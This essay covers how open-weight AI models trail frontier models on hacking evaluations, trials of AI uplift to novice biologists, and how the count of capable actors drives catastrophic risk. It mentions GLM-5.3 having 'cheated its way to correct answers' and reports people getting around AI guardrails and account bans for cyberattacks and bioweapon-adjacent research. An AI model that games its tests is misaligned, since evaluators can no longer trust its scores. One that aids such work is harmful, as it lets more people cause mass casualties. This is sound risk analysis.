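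Running a model at home is harder than paying to use one online, because the whole file has to fit in fast memory. Epoch estimated in August 2025 that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run open-weight models that matched the best models of six to twelve months before. It warned that developers often tune small models to the tests, so the lag in practical use is probably longer. The strongest open-weight models don't fit on such a card. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 needs about 2,800 gigabytes, and a top gaming card has 32. Users can rent a server instead, so a given level of capability becomes available first to people who can rent data-centre chips and later to people with a good home computer.

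### How far behind are downloadable models?

Evaluators measure the lag by testing an open-weight model, finding a closed model with a similar score, and counting the months between their releases. This method can understate the lag as defined earlier, because a company has a model's capabilities before it releases the model. Anthropic, for example, gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners in April 2026.

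AISI published its first such comparison in July 2026. It used 70 short hacking problems, from ones a data analyst might solve to ones that need over ten years' experience, and gave each model five attempts with up to 2.5 million tokens each. A longer test, "The Last Ones", simulated a company network of about 20 computers that takes an attacker 32 steps to work through. Each model had ten attempts at this test, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

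GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short problems as models released four months earlier. On the network it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of AISI, combines results from many tests using a method borrowed from school examinations. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each problem j a difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the problem with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)). CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, which lets it compare models that weren't all given the same tests. It reports ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a problem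 by ten.

In April 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier across five domains. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found GLM-5.2 comparable to a model from December 2025 overall and to one from February 2026 in hacking. In September, CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 was around four months behind, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Epoch's index of cyber ability put the same model six to seven months behind, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

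| Open-weight model | Evaluator | What it tested | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several, January to September 2025 | AISI | Hacking | 6–10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | Five domains | About 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Short hacking problems | 5 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | Overall | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short hacking problems | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Simulated network | Just under 7 |
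| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | CAISI, in The Straits Times | Hacking | About 4 |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Hacking | 6–7 |

The two government institutes also tested Kimi K3 together but did not state its lag in months. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished it in six or seven.

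Irregular, a security firm, is one of two private companies whose tests received more press attention. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on its set of multi-stage attack scenarios. Closed models began to solve some of them early in 2026, and Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve one. GLM-5.3 then completed three of 13 at least once. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) traces the same progression in closed models back to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, about seven months before Kimi K3. Leading closed models have since completed nine of ten and twelve of twelve scenarios in separate tests, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*, though the sets of scenarios weren't identical.

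The evaluation company Vals found a much smaller gap in November 2026, when it compared how many objectives models reached in two simulated company networks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, drawing on a report in WIRED, says a restricted OpenAI model reached 81% of them and a DeepSeek model that anyone can download reached 73%. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model.

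### Why the estimates disagree

Downloadable models generally lag further behind the frontier on longer tasks. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's short problems and nearly seven on the network attack, where it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short problems, but on the network it did worse than a model seven months older that was not at the frontier. The Vals test shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. In the harder of its two networks, where the attacker had to cross from one company into another, OpenAI's model reached 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's reached 21. AISI relies less on its network results because it has far fewer networks than short problems. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it can't keep to a plan.

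The software around a model can supply some of that planning. In a test by the company A Security, four AI agents worked together through the same 100 leads in purpose-built web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the planted flaws in every run, more than any of the five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. GLM-5.3 found 86%, level with the best of the closed models. The result is good evidence that a cheap model can do narrow hacking work as well as many expensive ones. It doesn't show that open-weight models have caught up with the frontier, because the test left out Anthropic's models and the agents started from a list of leads, which made the task easier.

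Evaluators also choose how much computing to allow. AISI found the same matches between open and closed models when it raised its limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens on a larger set of short problems, so the limit doesn't explain much there. But the same number of tokens costs more with some models than with others. For the $85 that one network attack costs with Opus, an attacker could make 71 attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Cheap retries can partly make up for low reliability. If a model succeeds once in ten tries, 22 tries give it a 90% chance of at least one success. This works only when failed attempts have no consequences, as in AISI's network, which has no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. In a real network, the early failures might alert someone.

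Neither institute tried to get the best possible performance out of the open-weight models. AISI made no special effort to tune them and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. CAISI tested the closed models with the developers' outer safeguards switched off to measure their full ability, but customers of OpenAI or Anthropic can't switch those safeguards off. The published lags therefore compare what anyone can download with what the leading companies have. This is the right comparison for the spread of a capability, but it overstates how much better a criminal would do with an ordinary account on a closed model than with an open-weight one.

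Old or published tests tend to make trailing models look closer to the leaders than they are. On the two published tests where CAISI recorded the highest scores, both in high-school mathematics, GLM-5.2 came within about a point of Mythos Preview or beat it, because both models scored near the maximum. On a programming test that CAISI keeps secret, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and Mythos Preview 80.1. Z.ai had claimed that its model fell between Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at programming, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on the secret test.

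Memory may explain some of the gap between published and secret tests. Irregular had GLM-5.3 look for flaws planted in open-source programs, and found that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Closed models also rely on memory, so this doesn't necessarily favor the followers, but it makes the scores a poor measure of how well either kind of model finds new flaws.

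Open-weight models can lag the frontier by more or less in hacking than in general ability. CAISI found GLM-5.2 two months closer to the frontier in hacking than overall. But Epoch's general index put the average lag of open-weight models at about three months in October 2025, half the lag that Barry reports for hacking. These results cover different dates and models, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but there is no basis for a rule that hacking ability spreads sooner or later than other abilities.

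The disagreement over GLM-5.3 matters most for anyone trying to prepare, because it comes down to whether the model has caught up with Mythos Preview. A lag of four months, counted back from August, points to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, while a lag of six or seven months points to January or February. Mythos Preview was a large jump in capability, about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's cyber index. A follower that scores slightly below it is matched with an older model instead, so a small difference in score can change the estimated lag by months.

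In Anthropic's own test, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, The Straits Times reported. In the company's account of its tests, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived" without its safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for restricting such models, so independent confirmation would be useful. CAISI's estimate is consistent with Anthropic's conclusion, but Epoch's is not.

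### A lag in months is not a gap in capability

How much weaker a follower is depends on both its lag and how fast the frontier moves. If the frontier's capability doubles every D months, a follower L months behind has 2^(−L/D) of the leader's capability. With a doubling time of four months, AISI's range of 4 to 7 months for the lag puts the best open-weight models at roughly 30% to 50% of the frontier's capability.

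"Capability" here means task length, measured by how long a skilled person would take to do the task. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months for hacking tasks. It later revised the doubling time since late 2024 to 4.7 months, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The table gives the follower's share of the leader's task length for doubling times of eight, 4.7 and four months.

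| Frontier doubles every | 4 months behind | 6 months behind | 7 months behind | 10 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 50% | 35% | 30% | 18% |
| 4.7 months | 55% | 41% | 36% | 23% |
| 8 months | 71% | 59% | 55% | 42% |

Open-weight models can trail frontier models by fewer months and still fall further behind in capability. At AISI's older rate of progress, the 2025 lag of 6 to 10 months meant that open-weight models could handle tasks 42% to 59% as long as frontier models could. At the newer rate, the 2026 lag of 4 to 7 months puts them at 36% to 55%. If progress sped up between the two periods, open-weight models narrowed the lag in months but lost ground in task length. If the faster rate already applied throughout 2025, they were at only 23% to 41% then and have since gained on both measures. The available figures are not enough to tell which is right.

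Even if the follower's lag stays constant, the absolute difference in capability grows. Suppose the leader can complete 16-hour tasks, that length doubles every four months, and the follower is four months behind, so it can complete 8-hour tasks. A year later, the leader can complete 128-hour tasks and the follower 64-hour tasks. The difference has grown from 8 hours to 64, though the follower can still complete tasks half as long as the leader's.

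Smooth doubling is an assumption, and the best models' hacking ability has lately improved in jumps. ExploitBench tests how well models build attacks from known flaws in the Chrome browser. In CAISI's July assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 21 on it and Mythos Preview, the best model tested, scored 57. Later that month Kimi K3 scored 32, the best result for an open-weight model until then, but the leading American models had reached 76. The gap widened from 36 points to 44.

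A model can be far behind the leading ones and still pass an important threshold. Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average. But it completed the 32-step network attack once, and AISI and CAISI conclude from this that it can attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

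## From having a tool to being able to use it

Kimi K3 attacked the simulated company network after its testers gave it a way in and told it what to do, which requires little of a user. Most dangerous technologies take far more skill to use, so a count of the people who have one overstates how many could do great harm with it. A *capable actor* has access to a capability above the catastrophic threshold and the skill and means to use it.

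Suppose, using invented numbers, that a million people have a tool, that turning it into a weapon takes ten steps, and that each person has a 50% chance of managing each step. Only about 1,000 of them will manage all ten. If better instruction raises the chance at each step to 60%, about 6,000 will, a sixfold increase in capable actors with no change in access.

In practice, people can repeat a failed step, and someone who is good at one step is usually good at the next, so more people would finish than this calculation suggests. Even so, modest help with every step can matter more than a large rise in the number of people who own the tool.

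### Knowledge that instructions leave out

Skill spreads slowly partly because people can't write all of it down. *Tacit knowledge* is practical skill that people learn by doing or from others, and that written instructions don't convey. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who define it as knowledge that people have not put into words "(and perhaps cannot)". The "perhaps" matters because some tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, can't be learned from a book, while some is merely unwritten, and a patient expert could explain it to anyone who asked.

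In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) concluded from the history of the bomb and its designers' recollections that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense become "uninvented", and a state that wanted them back would partly have to invent them again. Writing in The Independent, they recounted that Eugene Wigner had advised his fellow physicist Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that designed the bomb, because the job would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

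The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment produced only a design for a nuclear weapon, so the experiment is weaker evidence than it seems that such weapons can be reinvented quickly. Designing one may be quick and building it slow.

Biological weapons are a harder case, because living organisms vary and die. The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed former American and Soviet bioweapons scientists and studied the records of several programmes. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015), she argues that such work is slow, difficult and expensive, and rarely achieves what its sponsors expect, however much they spend. In an earlier article of the same name, she attributes much of the difficulty to how programmes organise and manage their work, and to whether their scientists can learn from one another. Secrecy makes these problems worse, because a hidden programme has to restrict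 who talks to whom. She finds the same constraints in large state programmes, in South Africa's smaller one and in a terrorist group.

She judges programmes by what their sponsors hoped for, which is a high bar, and a programme that falls short of it can still be dangerous. The Soviet programme disappointed its government, but an accidental release of anthrax from one of its military plants killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk in 1979. Most of her cases also predate the kits and commercial services that have since replaced some laboratory skills.

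### Aum Shinrikyo

The terrorist group in her study was Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek calls its biological programme the most extensive that any non-state group is known to have run. He relies mainly on a study led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, whose team interviewed imprisoned members.

By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan, as well as offices abroad. It was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had gone on to doctoral studies in virology, but he had little practical experience with bacteria. Another senior member was a doctor.

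From 1990 to 1993 the cult tried to make and spread two biological agents, and Danzig's team estimates that it produced hundreds of tonnes of material. In 1990 members sprayed it from trucks near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace. Nobody is known to have fallen ill, and the authorities didn't notice. One member reportedly fell into a production tank and nearly drowned, but showed no signs of poisoning. A second campaign may have killed some birds and pets.

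The cult then relied on a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin. Its attack on the Tokyo underground on 20 March 1995 killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500 (Zanders, *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, 2016). With the same leaders, money and intentions, the cult caused casualties with chemical weapons but none with biological ones, so the most likely explanation is the difference in skill required. Danzig drew the same conclusion. At the launch of his report, he said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained person can follow a recipe for a chemical agent (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

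Secrecy also hindered the cult considerably. It avoided buying microbes from recognised suppliers because it feared investigators could trace the purchase. When police arrested three of its leaders over a land fraud in 1990, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities.

Bleek warns against taking too much comfort from one very odd case. The cult was often careless, and it also looked into earthquake machines and giant mirrors in space. A more competent group might do better. But he notes that several problems would each have been enough to cause the failure. The cult probably never obtained a harmful strain of either organism, and if it had, it would probably have failed at a later stage. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, concluded from the failures that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

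### What an organisation has to supply

Some capabilities need many people to work together. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how much an organisation must change to use it. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. In this theory, expensive innovations stay with rich states, while cheap ones that disrupt established habits can go first to new groups, which have fewer habits to give up. Suicide bombing, for example, cost very little, but some long-established armed groups never adopted it while younger ones did.

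Being able to afford a capability meets only the first of Horowitz's two conditions. *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), by Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, argues that an army with enough money for an armed drone may still lack the organizational structure to use it. A large armed drone needs an industry that can build and integrate it, as well as trained crews, maintenance, secure communications, bases, and analysts who can find targets. Gilli and Gilli therefore expected drone warfare to spread more slowly than many people feared.

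Later events only partly support the Gillis' argument. Exporters sold finished aircraft to countries that could never have built them. But Iraq's mostly grounded fleet and the contractors who fly drones in eastern Libya fit the argument, since those buyers had aircraft without the organisation to run them. Hobby drones avoid this organisational barrier because they need no airfield or satellite link, and hundreds of armed groups now use them.

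### Can AI supply the missing skill?

An AI model might help a beginner as a good teacher does, by answering questions at each step and suggesting why something failed. *Uplift* is how much a tool improves a person's performance. Researchers measure it by comparing people who have the tool with similar people who have only ordinary resources, such as a search engine.

How much AI can help depends on how much of the barrier is hard to learn. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, an essay from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, object to treating all laboratory skill as one obstacle. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs weeks to months to learn to run a whole procedure reliably, months to years to learn to adapt it to new conditions, and years to learn to diagnose an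 unfamiliar failure. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, and point out that American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biology and related fields in 2022. Most of those graduates, though, had teachers and worked in laboratories that others had set up.

In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site tested what beginners could do without a teacher (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 the internet alone. The developers' filters against dangerous biology were off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt tasks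 that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus. They received training only in safety and, before the groups were split, in how to use AI models. They could try as often as they liked, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. After seeing the results, the team pooled all the tasks in one model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have reduced a novice's chances somewhat or more than doubled them.

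The trial was also too small to detect a moderate effect reliably. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but few in either group succeeded. They calculate that with so few successes, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds only about 36% of the time. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models don't help beginners by a very large amount, but weak evidence about whether they help moderately.

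The results give some support to both sides of the argument over tacit knowledge. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, although experts had expected that skill to require one. This fits what Jia and colleagues say about basic techniques. But about 94% of all participants failed to complete the whole sequence, even with the building, equipment and materials provided.

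### Why written tests and laboratory work disagree

AI helps novices far more on written tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices using AI with novices using only the internet on eight sets of biosecurity questions and problems, some of which allowed participants up to 13 hours. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that experts had also attempted. AISI has also reported that novices were more likely to write a feasible laboratory plan with AI than with the internet alone, and that leading models outperformed people with doctorates at troubleshooting.

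| What participants did | Success with AI | Success with internet only | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three core laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |
| One typical laboratory task, by statistical model (Hong and colleagues) | not given | not given | 1.42 | 0.74–2.62 |
| Written problems (Zhang) | not given | not given | 4.16 | 2.63–6.87 |

Part of the explanation is that experts write the problems used in written tests, putting them in technical terms and including the facts that matter. A novice at a bench has to notice that something is wrong, work out which detail is relevant, describe it, and judge whether the answer makes sense. In Zhang's comparison, the models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, which suggests that users did not get all the help the models could give. In the laboratory trial, 40% of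 the AI group never uploaded a photograph, and the people who used AI most did no better at growing cells than those who used it least. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, as one would expect if part of the skill is easier to show than to describe.

Someone doing laboratory work also has to succeed at every stage, as in the ten-step calculation, whereas a test-taker earns marks for each correct answer. If AI made success at each of the three core tasks 1.42 times as likely, and the tasks were independent, it would make finishing all three about 2.9 times as likely. Hong and colleagues' model gives a factor of 1.32 for the whole sequence, so the gains don't seem to multiply in this way, perhaps because the same few able people succeeded at every task.

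The models were also wrong much of the time. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint analysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with AI. It concentrated on one task that begins with a choice of materials, which a person can make correctly at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group who had asked for the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which seemed to be due to poor manual skill. But many had also asked for wrong materials, and then used those. Only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate among people with a workable plan was 41%.

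This weakens the case that hands-on skill was the main obstacle in 2025. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. But the 41% probably overestimates how many people would succeed with better advice. Those who picked the right materials despite bad advice were presumably among the more able, and more than half of them still failed.

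Novices may also be the wrong people to test. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI's help to experts matters more and will come first, since experts already have the manual skills and can spot a bad answer. In a 2026 test by Anthropic, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on a written planning exercise with AI and 0.37 without it, though the assessors judged none of the plans fully workable. A member of Active Site's team, writing for METR (2026), an institute that evaluates AI models, says that laboratory trials with teams of experts will be much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success in new research is hard to define.

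### What people with access have done

Records of misuse avoid the artificial conditions of a trial but lack a control group. The largest recent case comes from the security company CrowdStrike. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that a hacking group linked to China, which the company calls Vapor Panda, attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days from 17 October 2026. The group directed AI agents with a program that it ran mainly on DeepSeek's model. CrowdStrike said that about 140 of the targets were compromised, but it confirmed what the attackers did after breaking in at only nine. The agents sometimes issued more than 1,500 commands an hour, while a person hacking by hand typically issues up to 40.

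CrowdStrike concludes that such tools will let "small teams" scale up quickly, as quoted in National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026). The case supports that claim for a team that already knows how to hack, because Vapor Panda has been active since 2021 and a human operator was instructing the agents. AI gave this capable actor more reach but did not add a new one. The same is true of the state-linked groups studied by the Taiwanese company TeamT5, which more than doubled their attacks after handing routine work to AI, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. TeamT5 had seen no attack with the stronger Kimi K3, which it thinks is too expensive for the hackers to run.

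Better evidence that AI can replace skill comes from four smaller groups, whose attacks between May and August CrowdStrike also examined. Two of them had little technical expertise and still broke into several targets, according to NDTV's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Guardrails To Boost Cyberattacks, Says CrowdStrike*. They used no new techniques and succeeded against known weaknesses that the victims could have fixed. CrowdStrike could study the groups only because all four had left their servers open to anyone, so careless amateurs may be overrepresented in the sample. We also don't know how the two weaker groups would have done with the ready-made hacking tools that existed before AI. And CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, which gives it a reason to stress the threat.

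There is less evidence about biological weapons. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had used its Claude models for work that could support such weapons. *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) describes two of them. One was a grant application, linked to a military research institute, for research that would have made a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible. Anthropic blocked the request and banned the accounts, but the operator later regained access. In the other, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning work on bird flu. The project seemed to be at an early stage, and Anthropic's filters had kept the researcher on weaker models.

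The people involved were working scientists, and nothing in the published accounts shows a novice becoming dangerous. Anthropic said it could not "assert that they intended harm", and that the cases were evidence of what its models can do, not proof that anyone would use them to develop a weapon (CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). Much of the research could also help to make vaccines. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, so outsiders can't check its interpretation. The disclosure still establishes that skilled people with laboratories want this help and will go around restrictions to get it.

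The company says, though, that its 2025 models, including some of those in the laboratory trial, were "well below the threshold" at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, and that it can no longer say so with confidence about today's models (The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* (2026)). Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, still thinks that chatbots such as Claude have added relatively little to biological risk so far, according to a Greek summary of the *New York Times*'s analysis (enikos.gr's *New York Times*). He expects models trained directly on genetic data to add more.

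Hacking and biology probably differ because a cyberattack consists of text and commands, which an AI agent can send, check and correct without a person. Laboratory advice is useful only if someone can carry it out by hand.

### Skill as a product

Someone without a skill can also buy it, as the customers of spyware companies and DNA suppliers do. The security company CyCraft examined a smaller seller, a start-up with about ten employees that sold hacking software to at least four groups of hackers for roughly $44,500 to $74,000.

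Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, thinks laboratories run by AI agents can also reduce the expertise their users need. The paper discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into an experiment and run the machines. But people built AutoDNA, prepared its supplies, fixed some of its failures and interpreted some of its results, so the skill had moved from the person making the request to the staff. The demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, with no living cells.

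In a 2024 podcast summarised by George Mason University (2024), Ouagrham-Gormley responds to this line of argument by saying that new tools create new problems, which take new expertise to solve. That was true of AutoDNA, but less true of the older techniques that companies turned into kits. Her argument is strongest for projects that have to combine many techniques.

A repeat of the Active Site trial with current models would test this most directly. The first trial cost $1.9 million, which AI companies can afford, and it established how often unaided beginners succeed. By the standard formula, a new trial would need about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as in 2025, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. It would be more informative if it also included people with some laboratory training, and a group that could use automated equipment or send steps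 to a commercial service. If beginners with all of this still failed at about the old rate, tacit knowledge would look like a lasting barrier. If most of them succeeded, the number of people with access would become a much better guide to the number of capable actors.

A rise in the number of hacking attacks doesn't by itself show that more actors have become able to hack, because an experienced group running more AI agents would also raise the count. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September 2026 and 126 in October before the month was over. To find out how many capable actors were involved, investigators would have to establish who was behind each attack and whether they had ever broken into a network without AI.

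## How the number of capable actors changes the risk

Each capable actor adds to the chance that someone will attack. If n actors each have the same small probability p of attacking in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance of at least one attack that year is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

### The chance of at least one attack

If each of N independent actors has probability p of attacking in a given year, the chance that all of them refrain that year is (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one attacks is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N.

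Suppose each capable actor independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of attacking in a given year, a figure invented for illustration. With 10 capable actors, the chance of at least one attack in a year is 0.01%. With 1,000 it is about 1%, and with 100,000 about 63%. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes the chance of an engineered pandemic as proportional to the number of people with the skill and access to make one. That is a good approximation while the expected number of attacks is small, but the rise must slow as the probability approaches 100%. With 100,000 actors, there would be one attack a year on average, but 37% of years would have none and 26% would have two or more.

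Now suppose that there are 10 capable actors in the first year and that the number doubles every year.

| Year | Capable actors | Chance of an attack that year | Chance of an attack by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 160 | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 5,120 | 5% | 10% |
| 12 | 20,480 | 19% | 34% |
| 13 | 40,960 | 34% | 56% |
| 15 | 163,840 | 81% | 96% |

The cumulative chance passes one half in the thirteenth year. Halving p delays that by only one year, because one more doubling of N makes up for it, and cutting p to a tenth delays it by about 3.3 years. When spread is exponential, slowing or capping it helps far more than making the average actor less dangerous. If N doubled every two years, the chance would pass one half after about 23 years. If N stopped growing at 1,000, that would take about 75 years.

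### More power or more actors

The expected loss per year is N × p × S, where S is the severity of one attack. A thousandfold rise in N therefore increases it as much as a thousandfold rise in S. The table uses the same p and an invented starting point of 10 actors whose attacks would each kill 100,000 people.

| | Start | 1,000 times the power | 1,000 times the actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable actors | 10 | 10 | 10,000 |
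| Deaths per attack | 100,000 | 100 million | 100,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | 10 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance of an attack in a year | 0.01% | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| Chance of an attack in 50 years | 0.5% | 0.5% | 99% |

If more actors had the technology, there would be about five attacks in 50 years, and governments could learn from the first. If the technology instead became more powerful, there would most likely be no attacks in that time, which would look like safety, but a single attack could kill 100 million people. Anyone concerned mainly with the survival of civilisation should worry more about the second case.

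Deterrence works better against a few powerful actors than against many small ones. A government has cities and wealth to lose, and a state that comes under missile attack can usually tell who fired. If 10,000 people could have released a germ, the victims may not know whom to punish, or even that the outbreak was deliberate. Being able to identify attackers wouldn't always deter them, because some accept their own death.

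A small number of actors can still be very dangerous. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) reports one estimate, drawn from records of near misses, that the United States and the Soviet Union had less than a 50% chance of avoiding nuclear war. If the chance was exactly 50% over the 42 years from the first Soviet test to 1991, the yearly risk was about 1.6%, the same as about 1,650 actors with a p of 1 in 100,000 would create. Other scholars, including Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, think the risk of nuclear war was always very low.

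The number of capable actors also changes whom analysts need to watch. For nuclear weapons, they follow a few governments and their incentives to strike first, and a small improvement in relations between two states can lower the risk a great deal. (Even here, counting governments can be misleading. Bostrom notes that during the coup attempt of August 1991, the plotters held all three Soviet nuclear briefcases.) When thousands of individuals have the capability, the danger comes from a few unusual people whom nobody can identify in advance.

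### What counts towards N

N counts only the actors capable of causing a catastrophe, so it is zero until someone gains that capability. Growth in the technology's power at the frontier creates the risk, and spread then increases the risk by raising N.

The number of capable actors can also jump. If a million people already use a tool that is slightly too weak to cause mass harm, one improvement could make all of them, or at least those with the skill to use it, capable of mass harm at once, even if the tool gained no new users.

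The threshold can also move, because it depends on the state of the world as well as on the technology. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) points out that whether a germ can cause a pandemic depends partly on people's existing immunity to it. Vaccinating most people can therefore lower N without taking any technology away from anyone.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white, meaning beneficial, and some are grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck. He hypothesises that the urn contains at least one black ball. If so, continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world is governed very differently. He defines devastation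 as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

Bostrom's main example of dangerous spread is "easy nukes". He asks what would have happened if a nuclear explosion had needed only some glass, some metal and a battery, rather than scarce material.

1. Research will at some point make mass destruction easy for individuals or small groups.
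2. A small fraction of people, which he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would use such a technology even at great cost to themselves.
3. States can't watch everyone closely enough to stop all such people, and they have no reliable way to agree on controls.
4. Once enough people have the technology, some of them will belong to the residual, and devastation follows.

He thinks it plausible that the residual is more than one person in a million, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. If each destroyed one city, that would be far more than enough to destroy most of the world's large cities. For the third step, he imagines a government that tries to ban nuclear physics. Excluded physicists would guess the reason, some would tell colleagues, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery. Confiscating all the glass, metal and batteries would be no easier.

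The easier an attack is, the less destructive it has to be to threaten civilisation. Bostrom imagines a small nuclear bomb that takes five moderately skilled people a year to build, and thinks most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a germ that kills billions after one release, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

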